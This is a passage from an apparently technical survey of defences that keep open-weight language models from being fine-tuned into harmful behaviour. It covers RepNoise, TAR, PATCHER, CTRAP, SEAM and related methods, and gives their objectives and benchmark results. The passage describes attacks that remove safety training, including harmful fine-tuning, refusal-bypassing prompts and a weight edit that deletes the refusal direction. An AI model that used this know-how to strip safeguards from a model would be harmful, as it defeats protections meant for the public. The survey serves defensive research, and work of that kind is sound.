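The team reported many failures of the defence. Training on 10,000 examples raised harmfulness to 0.74 at a learning rate about four times higher than in the main tests. The defence also failed after a second epoch at the higher learning rates. Rosati and colleagues later tested the publicly released RepNoise model at five learning rates. At the lowest, fewer than 10% of its answers were harmful after about 2,600 steps, but at each of the other four, more than 60% were harmful within about 220 steps.

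Attacking with a different harmful dataset was just as damaging. The team defended a model with BeaverTails, then trained it on harmful answers to 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful questions. Its harmfulness score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the HEx-PHI attack's score to 0.01. RepNoise therefore seems to protect against little beyond the kinds of data the defender has collected. Defending with BeaverTails even made the model more vulnerable to the mildest attack with toxic text, raising its toxicity score from 0.40 to 0.63.

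The paper also describes RepNoise as a defence against two attacks that use no explicitly harmful answers, but the results are unimpressive. Training on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant raised the undefended model's harmfulness rating from 1.02 to 4.2 out of 5, and the RepNoise model's from 1.03 to 3.4. After training on ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model was more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 compared with 1.68.

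Small changes to the defence could also ruin it. Each row of the table shows one change and the model's harmfulness score after training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00008.

| Change to the defence | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta$ ten times larger | 0.38 |
| $\beta$ ten times smaller | 0.75 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
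| Random seed 17 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 pairs of answers instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| No noise term | 0.71 |
| No ascent term | 0.74 |
| No masking of the shared question | 0.74 |

The random seed affects only things like the order of the examples, so a method that works with one seed and fails with two others is not dependable. (Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that seed 17 gave a stronger defence, which contradicts its own table.) The team chose the settings from a grid of 630 combinations, and its published search results use this same attack. The headline score of 0.12 is therefore closer to the best of many attempts than to a typical result.

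### The retest

Later in 2024, Huang and colleagues compared RepNoise with Booster and found that RepNoise gave almost no protection. The table shows harmful scores after user fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful.

| Customer's task and model | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, Llama2-7B | 33.7 | 32.1 |
| AG News, Llama2-7B | 30.7 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 23.2 | 23.8 |
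| AlpacaEval, Llama2-7B | 40.7 | 36.5 |
| SST2, Gemma2-9B | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma2-9B | 26.4 | 26.2 |
| SST2, Qwen2-7B | 25.5 | 33.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | 37.9 | 25.4 |

Across the eight tests, RepNoise lowered the harmful score by an average of 1.7 points. The two large differences, both on Qwen2-7B, were in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning can reshape the activations again despite the noise, but they didn't measure the activations to check.

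One paper found that RepNoise had a large effect, while the other found almost none. Their different measures of harm can't explain this, because each paper compares RepNoise with an undefended model using its own measure. The papers also applied RepNoise in very different ways.

| | *Representation Noising* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama2-7B-chat, already safety-trained | Llama2-7B, not safety-trained |
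| Harmful examples for the defence | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Epochs of defence | 1 | 20 |
| Learning rate of defence | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Weights trained | The model's own | A rank-32 LoRA adaptor |
| Search for good settings | Extensive | None reported |
| Data in the attack | Up to 10,000 harmful examples | 100 harmful and 900 harmless |
| Epochs of attack | 1 | 20 |
| Learning rate of attack | 0.00003 to 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

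The starting model is probably the most important difference. Rosati's team tried RepNoise on Llama2-7B without safety training, and it failed too. The defence lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but fine-tuning on even 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00006 raised it to 0.69, close to the undefended model's 0.73. The team lists an already aligned model as a requirement in its slides. Huang and colleagues used RepNoise as the alignment training itself, so they may have tested it under conditions where its designers already knew it didn't work.

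The length of the defence training could also have mattered. In the original experiments, training for two epochs instead of one ruined the defence, and the retest used 20. The retest's learning rate was also 25 times higher, although the two rates are not directly comparable because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights. Huang and colleagues searched for the best settings for Vaccine and Lisa, but for Representation Noising they took $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$ from the original paper. Because that paper swaps the two symbols, they could have attached the numbers to the wrong terms.

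The attack is a less likely explanation. The retest trained the model on 100 harmful examples 20 times each, for 2,000 exposures, while the strongest original attack used 10,000 different examples. Repetition alone did not defeat the original defence, since 25 epochs on 100 BeaverTails examples left harmfulness at 0.06. But that attack used large batches and took only about 50 steps, compared with 2,000 in the retest.

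Neither group tested the other's method thoroughly. Rosati's RepNoise team tried only two settings for Vaccine and found almost no benefit, while Vaccine's designers found that their method beat RepNoise. A fairer retest would give the model ordinary safety training, apply RepNoise for one epoch, and search for good settings over several random seeds. Even if that reproduced the original result, a provider would have to repeat the search for each new model. Rosati's team, for example, needed a defence learning rate 50 times higher for Llama2-13B-chat than for the 7B version.

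## TAR: training against a simulated attacker

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), released in August 2024, simulates attacks of 64 training steps during the defence and trains the model on the outcome. Booster also does this, but simulates only a single step. Representation Noising changes the model's activations on harmful text without simulating an attack.

### The ancestor: Self-Destructing Models

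The idea is older than the research on harmful fine-tuning. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to publish models that would be no more useful for a chosen harmful task than a model with random weights. They adapted meta-learning, from which Booster later borrowed a shortcut. In meta-learning, an inner loop trains a copy of the model on a task, and an outer loop measures the result and adjusts the starting weights to improve it.

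Henderson and colleagues kept both loops but adjusted the starting weights so that the inner loop would fail. If $d(w)$ is the loss on a task the model should still do, $h$ is the loss on the harmful task, and $w_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps of harmful training, their method looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; d(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(w_k)$$

The method also strengthens the simulated attacker by training its learning rate and output layer to make the attack succeed. When a task has only two labels, a model can get a very high loss by swapping them, but an attacker can easily swap them back. The method therefore applies the best simple correction to the model's outputs before it measures the loss.

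The team trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognize people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with neutral ones, since even a model with random weights could otherwise pass 90% accuracy after ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model ended up about as bad at identifying gender as a model with random weights, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. An inner loop of 16 steps was enough for this, while a version with no inner loop gave no visible protection.

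This is good evidence that simulating the attack matters, but only for one narrow task that the defender knew in advance. Henderson and colleagues left testing on larger models and on related but different harmful datasets to future work.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta with eight billion weights. They assumed an attacker who downloads the weights and can run about 500 training steps. They mainly wanted to keep the model from regaining hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry or hacking, but they also tried to preserve its refusals of harmful requests.

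TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist an attack. For hazardous knowledge, the team trained the model to map its activations on hazardous text to random vectors. TAR then looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; -\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}} \left[ S(a(w)) \right] + \lambda_r \, r(w)$$

Here $a(w)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{A}$. $S$ is the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text, a measure of how undecided it is about the next word. The retain term, $r$, protects general ability:

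$$r(w) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ L(w; x) + \| z_w(x) - z_{w_0}(x) \|^2 \right]$$

The first part is the usual loss on harmless text $x$. The second keeps the activations $z_w(x)$ close to those of $w_0$, the model at the start of this phase of training.

Each outer step has four parts:

1. Choose an attack at random and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the model, saving the weights at regular intervals.
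2. At each saved point, calculate the gradient of the entropy term on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
3. Return to the original weights and calculate the gradient of the retain term.
4. Update the original weights with a weighted sum of these gradients.

The saved points greatly reduce computation, because each one serves as the end of a shorter attack. Like Booster, TAR ignores second derivatives. It treats the attack's change to the weights as fixed, so it can apply a gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

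### Why entropy

Henderson and colleagues used an outer loss that rewards a high prediction error after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training with this loss can diverge, because the error has no upper limit. They also found that the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly brought it back down.

An example with a four-word vocabulary shows how prediction error and entropy differ. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.001 and one wrong word 0.997. Its prediction error is 6.9, and would be higher if the correct word were even less likely. Its entropy is only 0.02, because the model is almost certain. If it instead gives all four words a probability of 0.25, its error falls to 1.4, but its entropy rises to 1.4, the highest possible value. Training for high entropy therefore pushes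 a model toward giving every word the same probability, and entropy can't rise beyond that point. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.8.

With entropy as the outer loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. The team aimed to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value. Each increase in the inner loop's length, from 8 to 64 steps, kept the loss flat for longer during a 1,000-step attack.

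### Which attacks to simulate

For biology, the team sampled six simulated attacks, which combined three kinds of training data with two learning rates. They added one kind, a mixture of harmless and hazardous text in separate phases, after attacks of this type broke earlier versions of TAR. The addition lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous biology after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though the real attacks lasted 500 steps and the simulated ones 64.

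This suggests that a defender can patch a known weakness, but that TAR may not cover an attack the defender didn't anticipate. All six simulated attacks trained every weight in the model, and TAR's resistance to attacks that used LoRA was uneven. That matters for a fine-tuning service, since LoRA is a cheap way to run customers' jobs.

### The 2024 results

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics close to dangerous ones but not dangerous themselves. They ran 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, usually for 500 steps, varying the data, optimizer and other settings. The percentages of correct answers in the table come from the revised version of the paper. LLMU, a method for making a model unlearn a subject, was the most resistant of the alternatives.

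| | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, undefended | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| LLMU, after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, undefended | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The attacks recovered most of the knowledge that LLMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR also reduced general knowledge by 10.6 points on average, a serious failure of stability. In the biology model, the initial safeguard alone accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost. Putting less weight on the entropy term reduced the drop to 4.8 points but raised accuracy after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

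When TAR was used without the initial safeguard, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 47.3% before the attacks to 35.5% after them, so training on the subject made the model worse at it. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the model's general knowledge was poor after failed attacks. TAR therefore seems to work partly by letting harmful training damage the model. The team considers this the attacker's problem, but warns that an honest user whose data contains some hazardous text could end up with a bad model too. Harmless training still works. Training on economics texts raised the biology model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its hazardous knowledge.

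The results were much weaker for refusals, the test closest to the harmful fine-tuning a customer might carry out. Here the outer loss rewarded the model for preferring refusals to harmful answers after the attack. The team then trained the model on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests and tested it with prompts designed to get around refusals. These prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model after the same training. Before any attack, TAR had raised the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. It also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

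Training used eight A100 GPUs. The hazardous-knowledge safeguards took 750 outer steps, each running a 64-step simulated attack, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. The team lists the compute needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

The claim about how long TAR resists has also been scaled back. Outside researchers found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training examples. The team then discovered a software bug that had made the test attacks reuse example orders from the defence. With the bug fixed, five repeats of one attack made no progress for 500 steps, but their results varied after that. Researchers now use TAR mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

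### TAR and Booster compared

Huang and colleagues compared the two objectives by reducing TAR to a single attack step. In the notation used here, with $f$ for the loss on alignment data and $h$ for the harmful loss, they are

$$\text{TAR:} \quad \min_w \; r(w) - \lambda \, S\big(w - \alpha \nabla h(w)\big)$$

$$\text{Booster:} \quad \min_w \; f(w) + \lambda \left[ h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right]$$

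| | TAR | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the first term | Keep general abilities | Learn safe answers |
| Data for the first term | Harmless text | Alignment data |
| Full simulated attack | 64 steps, with varied settings | One step of fixed length |
| Measure in the second term | Entropy (for hazardous knowledge) | Prediction error |
| What the second term rewards | A high value after the attack | A small fall during the attack |

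Suppose that a short simulated attack lowers the harmful loss of three hypothetical models as follows, and that both objectives use this loss as their measure. The last row is the important one.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model E | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Model F | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Model F scores better under TAR's form of the objective, and Model E scores better under Booster's. Model F looks safer after this attack, but if the losses kept falling at the same rates, its loss would be lower than Model E's after four such attacks, at 1.0 compared with 1.3. Model E's weakness is its low initial harmful loss, which real Booster models share. Ideally, the loss would be both high and flat, which is what Tamirisa and colleagues were aiming for.

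The formulas suggest why Huang and colleagues' early attempt at the first form, with prediction error as the measure, ended with a model that repeated a single word. If the harmful loss rises by 5 at every setting of the weights, the first objective improves by $5\lambda$ and the second doesn't change. The first form therefore rewards a model for getting worse at predicting harmful text, without limit, and a model that repeats one word predicts it very badly. Booster removes this incentive by subtracting the loss after the step from the loss before it, while TAR uses a measure with a ceiling. The failed trial is evidence against maximizing prediction error, but it doesn't count against TAR.

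### Later two-level methods

Running a new attack for every outer step takes a lot of compute, and two later methods produce the attacks differently. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network. The hypernetwork learns to generate harmful LoRA adaptors, and the defender learns to stay safe when they are attached, so the attacker improves along with the defence instead of following a fixed list of settings. According to Ray's summary, *Antidote(research paper)*, the method was up to 27.4% more robust than others across 52 attacks and reduced scores on standard ability tests by less than 0.5%. If these results hold up, the method removes TAR's largest use of compute.

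PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs a longer attack and then reuses it. An attack of 300 steps changes the weights by some amount $\delta$. The defender keeps $\delta$ fixed for the next 1,000 steps and minimizes

$$\alpha f(w + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) f(w)$$

so that the model gives safe answers both with and without the damage. Here $\alpha$, set to 0.5, balances the two. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 attack steps, while a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would need 4.5 million. Nothing in the objective rewards a high harmful loss, so it avoids the incentive behind the collapse, though the harmful loss during simulated attacks rose anyway.

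The researchers justify the longer attack with an upper limit on the relative error in the defender's gradient. If the simulated attack lasts $s$ steps and the real one lasts $n$, with $n \ge s$, then for a small learning rate $\eta$ the limit is approximately

$$\eta \left[ A n + B (n - s) \right]$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ describe the loss. Matching the lengths of the simulated and real attacks removes the second term. The first term, which grows with the length of the real attack, remains because the method ignores second derivatives. In practice, 50 simulated steps gave little protection, and the benefit levelled off after about 300. Reusing $\delta$ for 1,000 defence steps per attack instead of 200 raised the share of harmful answers on one test after fine-tuning from 8.8% to 18.2%.

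The researchers compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, after attacks that trained all its weights. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged fully harmful, for two sources of harmful training data and two sets of test prompts. It also shows how much performance the model lost to alignment.

| | BeaverTails data, BeaverTails prompts | BeaverTails data, AdvBench prompts | Toxic-DPO data, AdvBench prompts | Hours | Memory (GB) |
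|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 38.8 | 56.0 | 76.1 | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | 48.5 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| Booster | 43.4 | 57.4 | 77.7 | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 79.6 | 91.2 | 97.0 | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 18.1 | 18.2 | 71.4 | 2.25 | 44.1 |

TAR did far worse than ordinary alignment. This may be because these tests started from a model with no safety training, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues started from one that already refused harmful requests. PATCHER did much better than the rest when the attack used BeaverTails, the dataset used for its simulated attacks. Against Toxic-DPO, a dataset not used in its training, its advantage over ordinary alignment on the AdvBench prompts shrank from 38 points to 5.

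## CTRAP and SEAM: making harmful training ruin the model

TAR seems to work partly by letting harmful training damage the model. Three methods from 2025 are designed to cause this damage. The attacker can still train the model, but the result should be too broken to help anyone. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen defences by whether they try to keep the loss on harmful data high or to make harmful training degrade general ability, which it calls self-destruction. A method can attempt both.

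In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why a defender might want harmful training to ruin the model. They defended Llama2-7B with Representation Noising or with NPO, a method for making a model unlearn chosen answers, and then trained it on 500 harmful examples. Both defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the harmful loss was close to that of an undefended model. The researchers concluded that a capable model can quickly relearn what a defender erases, so the defence should destroy that capability whenever someone trains the model to do harm.

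### CTRAP: a collapse one step away

CTRAP (Collapse Trap) defines collapse as answering every prompt with the same word, such as "error". For a prompt $x$ with an ordinary answer $y$ of $|y|$ words, the collapse loss is

$$C(w) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln p(\text{error} \mid x, y_{<t}; w)$$

averaged over a set of general conversations. Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.99 at every position, the loss is 0.01. If it gives it one in a million, as a working model might, the loss is 13.8.

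Minimizing this loss directly would produce a useless model. CTRAP instead minimizes it at the weights the model would have after one simulated step of harmful training:

$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda \, C\big(w - \alpha \nabla h(w)\big)$$

As before, $f$ is the alignment loss and $h$ is the harmful loss. CTRAP simulates a step much as Booster does, but then measures how close the model is to repeating "error" rather than how far the harmful loss fell.

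Ordinary fine-tuning shouldn't trigger the trap, for two reasons. First, the alignment data includes 5,000 ordinary conversations as well as 5,000 refusals, so the model has to work normally at its actual weights. Second, harmless training should move the weights in a different direction from the simulated step. The objective doesn't measure the effect of a harmless step, however, so the second reason depends on experimental evidence.

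Yi and colleagues tested three models against two kinds of attack. In one, the customer's data consisted of 100 to 500 examples, all harmful. In the other, it consisted of 500 examples that mixed SST2 film reviews with harmful data. Training lasted 20 epochs. The table shows harmful scores for the strongest attack of each kind.

| | Llama2-7B, 500 harmful | Gemma2-9B, 500 harmful | Qwen2-7B, 500 harmful | Llama2-7B, p = 25% | Gemma2-9B, p = 25% | Qwen2-7B, p = 25% |
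|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 52.6 | 65.5 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Representation Noising | 53.4 | 62.6 | 45.3 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| Booster | 68.4 | 66.9 | 44.1 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| CTRAP | 30.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

(The paper's summary of all three models swaps the averages for Booster and Representation Noising under the fully harmful attacks, so this table uses the detailed results.)

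CTRAP did far better than the others when all the data was harmful. After such an attack, one model began its answer to a question about swear words with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until it ran out of space. But on Llama2-7B, the protection weakened as the attack used more examples. The harmful score was 2.7 after training on 300 examples, 12.8 after 400 and 30.7 after 500. This is probably because harmful answers are fluent text, so each step of training on them also teaches the model to write words other than "error", and enough steps could undo the collapse. The experiments stopped at 500 examples, so they don't show how much further the score would rise.

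The result also depends on the settings of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. With 100 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the default of 0.1 for both gave a harmful score of 2.2. Changing either $\lambda$ to 1 or $\alpha$ to 0.01 raised the score to 12.2, barely better than the 13.0 from ordinary alignment.

CTRAP barely changed accuracy on clean customer data. Averaged over the three models, accuracy with CTRAP was 93.7% on SST2, 84.9% on AG News and 40.7% on GSM8K, compared with 93.0%, 85.6% and 40.7% for ordinary alignment. Alignment took 2.8 times as long with CTRAP.

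Yi and colleagues don't measure general ability after an attack, an important omission because the method is meant to destroy that ability. They do plot the collapse loss during fine-tuning and describe it as rising when the data is harmful. By their formula, a rising loss means the model is moving away from collapse, so they may have plotted it with the sign reversed. The repeated "error" in the sample answers is clearer evidence that the trap works.

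### SEAM: opposing the gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to arrange the weights so that every training step that lowers the loss on harmful data raises the loss on harmless data. SEAM doesn't specify what a broken model should output.

Let $b(w)$ be the loss on harmless instructions. After a small step of harmful training, it becomes approximately

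$$b(w - \eta \nabla h) \approx b(w) - \eta \, \|\nabla b\| \, \|\nabla h\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and harmful training also improves the model at harmless tasks. If they are perpendicular, it is 0 and the harmless loss barely changes. If they are directly opposed, it is −1 and the harmless loss rises as fast as it can for a step of that length. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible. In simplified form, its objective is

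$$\min_w \; \alpha f(w) - \ln h(w) + \beta \cos\theta(w)$$

The middle term raises the harmful loss, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating, and $f$, the loss on refusals written by GPT-4o, keeps the model stable.

Minimizing the cosine means finding out how each gradient turns as the weights change, which requires second derivatives. For a model with seven billion weights, these would fill a table with about 49 quintillion entries. SEAM never builds the table. It only needs the table's effect along one direction $d$, which it can estimate from two gradients:

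$$H_h d \approx \frac{\nabla h(w + \epsilon d) - \nabla h(w)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $H_h$ is the table of second derivatives of the harmful loss. With a single weight, if the gradient is 2.000 at the current weight and 2.003 after moving it by 0.001, the curvature is about 3. SEAM does the same for the harmless loss, so the estimate takes four gradients per step, two for each loss. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces the error, but a very small one causes rounding problems. Wang and colleagues used 0.001 and found 0.000001 too small and 0.01 too large. The coupling term roughly tripled the training time.

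They built the defence with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. In their main tests, they attacked Llama2-7B-chat with 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps and repeated each attack 20 times. They measured ability as the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where a score of about 25 is close to guessing.

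| Attacker's learning rate | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The undefended model kept nearly all its ability in every attack, so SEAM caused the collapse, which appeared only in the stronger attacks. In sample answers, the defended model still refused fluently at a learning rate of 0.00005 but wrote strings of disconnected words at 0.0001. When Wang and colleagues cut $\beta$ to a hundredth of its default, the attack at 0.0001 produced a harmful score of 67.5 and an ability score of 47.3. The protection against strong attacks therefore came from the coupling term, and raising the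 harmful loss alone was not enough.

The SEAM model could still learn harmless tasks. It reached 94.4% on SST2, compared with 94.0% for the original model, and 17.3% on GSM8K, compared with 18.8%.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmful score exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30, and they report no successes in their main tests on Llama2. By that standard, some attacks in their other tests succeeded. Llama3.2-3B reached a harmful score of 17.5 with an ability of 40.4, and Llama3.1-8B reached 12.6 with 35.5. Llama2 reached a harmful score of 11.7 with an ability of 49.7 after a mild attack using categories of harm missing from the defence data. These harmful scores are still far below the undefended models', but the attacked models were neither fully resistant nor fully broken. SEAM also lowered Llama3.1-8B's ability by 6.3 points before any attack, compared with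 0.8 for Llama2.

Other researchers tested SEAM and TAR and reached the conclusion in their title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

The collapse is hard to reverse. Fifty epochs of training on 10,000 harmless examples raised a destroyed model's ability score only from 24.5 to 25.5. But someone who downloaded the weights can keep a copy and start again with different settings, so a collapse loses them only one training run. An attacker can also edit the weights without training. One such edit, which removes the internal direction associated with refusing, succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the original. Adding longer and more varied refusals to SEAM's training cut this to 36%.

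### A model with two weights

An invented example shows how opposed gradients produce collapse and why they may not always do so. Suppose a model has two weights, both zero at release, and its losses are

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 3)^2, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + w_1 - w_1 w_2)^2$$

At release the harmful gradient is $(-3, 0)$ and the harmless gradient is $(1, 0)$. They point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 and SEAM's coupling term is at its minimum. The table shows training at a learning rate of 0.1, first on the harmful loss alone and then on the sum of the two losses.

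| Steps | Harmful loss, harmful data only | Harmless loss | Harmful loss, both kinds of data | Harmless loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.36 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 6.61 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 7.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on harmful data alone changes only $w_1$. The model learns the harmful task perfectly, and its harmless loss rises to almost 16 times its starting value. When the data includes both tasks, the harmless loss first rises to about 1.2, but then changes in $w_2$ cancel the damage. The weights approach $(3, 4/3)$, where both losses are zero.

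If $w_2$ had no effect on either loss, training on both would stop at $w_1 = 1$ with each loss at 2, and the model would be mediocre at both tasks. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model has spare weights that can repair the damage. Opposed gradients at release don't rule out such a repair, because they describe only the slope at that point. A real model has billions of weights, so some change to them can probably repair the damage, though finding it may take a lot of training.

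Wang and colleagues tested this by penalizing the attack at 0.00005 for losing ability on Alpaca. As they increased the penalty's weight, the harmful score rose from 3.1 to 9.4, while ability rose only from 42.7 to 44.6. The two tasks were therefore hard to separate within 250 steps. They did not try a longer attack with this penalty.

### Self-Degraded Defense: good answers to the wrong questions

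Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without a simulated attack or gradient coupling. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired about 8,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with well-written answers to unrelated questions, drawn from Alpaca and the similar LIMA dataset. A request for help with cyberbullying might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They used a text-similarity model to replace any answer that happened to be relevant, then fine-tuned for 500 steps.

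The argument is that harmful fine-tuning makes the compliant answer more likely and the model's existing answer less likely. The attacker loses nothing of value if the existing answer is a refusal, but if it is a good answer to some other question, training against it should make the model worse at producing good answers in general.

The last step is doubtful. A model can become less likely to describe J.K. Rowling when someone asks about cyberbullying, yet still describe her when someone asks about her. Chen and colleagues offer a derivation, but the term they expect training to reduce describes an ideal model, which training doesn't change. Their theorem shows only that, under simplifying assumptions, harmful training can reduce general ability in some cases. Experiments are needed to tell whether SDD creates one of these cases.

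They attacked Llama2-7B-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples from another dataset, AdvBench. The share of answers with the highest possible harm rating reached 80.0% for the original model after 100 examples and stayed at zero for SDD. Before any attack, however, SDD's average harm rating was worse: 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original model, probably because SDD replaces refusals with odd answers. A variant that begins each answer with a refusal gave similar protection.

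The effect on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge was large.

| Llama2-7B-chat | MMLU (% correct) | OpenBookQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| With SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless training | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful training | 29.3 | 13.8 |

The table doesn't include results for the original model after the same harmful training, so it can't show how much of the loss SDD caused. Harmful training sometimes causes such a loss by itself, as Hossain and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. But in the SEAM experiments, the undefended Llama2-7B-chat lost only about two points of ability. So SDD may have caused much of the loss, though the attacks differed too much to be sure.

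### An honest customer with a few bad examples

Deliberately collapsing the model makes most sense against someone who trains it only on harmful data. If a customer's model broke because they had accidentally uploaded a few harmful examples, the defence would have failed.

A first-order estimate suggests how many bad examples it would take. If a share $p$ of the data is harmful, the average gradient is $(1-p)\nabla b + p\nabla h$. Suppose the gradients are exactly opposed and the harmful one is $r$ times as long. The harmless loss then rises only if

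$$p\,r > 1 - p$$

The harmful gradient would have to be more than 19 times as long as the harmless one at a harmful ratio of 5%, but only four times as long at 20%. A defence that raises the harmful loss may also lengthen its gradient, which would make an accident more dangerous.

SEAM passes the one direct test. Wang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails examples into Alpaca and trained at a learning rate of 0.00005. With 5% harmful data, the SEAM model had a harmful score of 5.5, compared with 27.5 for the undefended model, and an ability score of 52.6. With 20%, it scored 9.5 against 76.6, and its ability was still 50.8. The customer would get back a working and fairly safe model. (The harmful scores for SEAM in this test are almost identical, number for number, to those in the test with the ability penalty, so one set may be a copying error.)

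The test was also favourable because Alpaca is the dataset that SEAM used to represent harmless tasks. General instructions repair general ability while the harmful examples damage it. If a customer trains a model only to sort film reviews, that training repairs much less of the damage, and the estimate above would no longer apply. The model could end up sorting reviews well but doing worse at everything else.

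There is less evidence on CTRAP. Its harmful scores on mixed data were low, but a low score could come from a model that still refuses or from one that answers everything with "error". Yi and colleagues report that mixed data caused the same trend as purely harmful data, but more slowly, which suggests at least some damage. They measured accuracy on film reviews only after training on clean data. Chen and colleagues did not test mixed data.

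The clean-data results are therefore weaker evidence of trainability than they seem. A better sign for SEAM is a test with 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like those a security company or a clinic might upload. After training on them, the model's ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and it wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts instead of 16%.

The missing measurement for CTRAP would be easy to make. In their tests of BECON, Nguyen and colleagues reported accuracy on the customer's task at every harmful ratio. On GSM8K, accuracy was 16.0% with clean data and 15.6% when a quarter of the data was harmful.

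## Vulnerability-Aware Alignment: choosing which safety examples to strengthen

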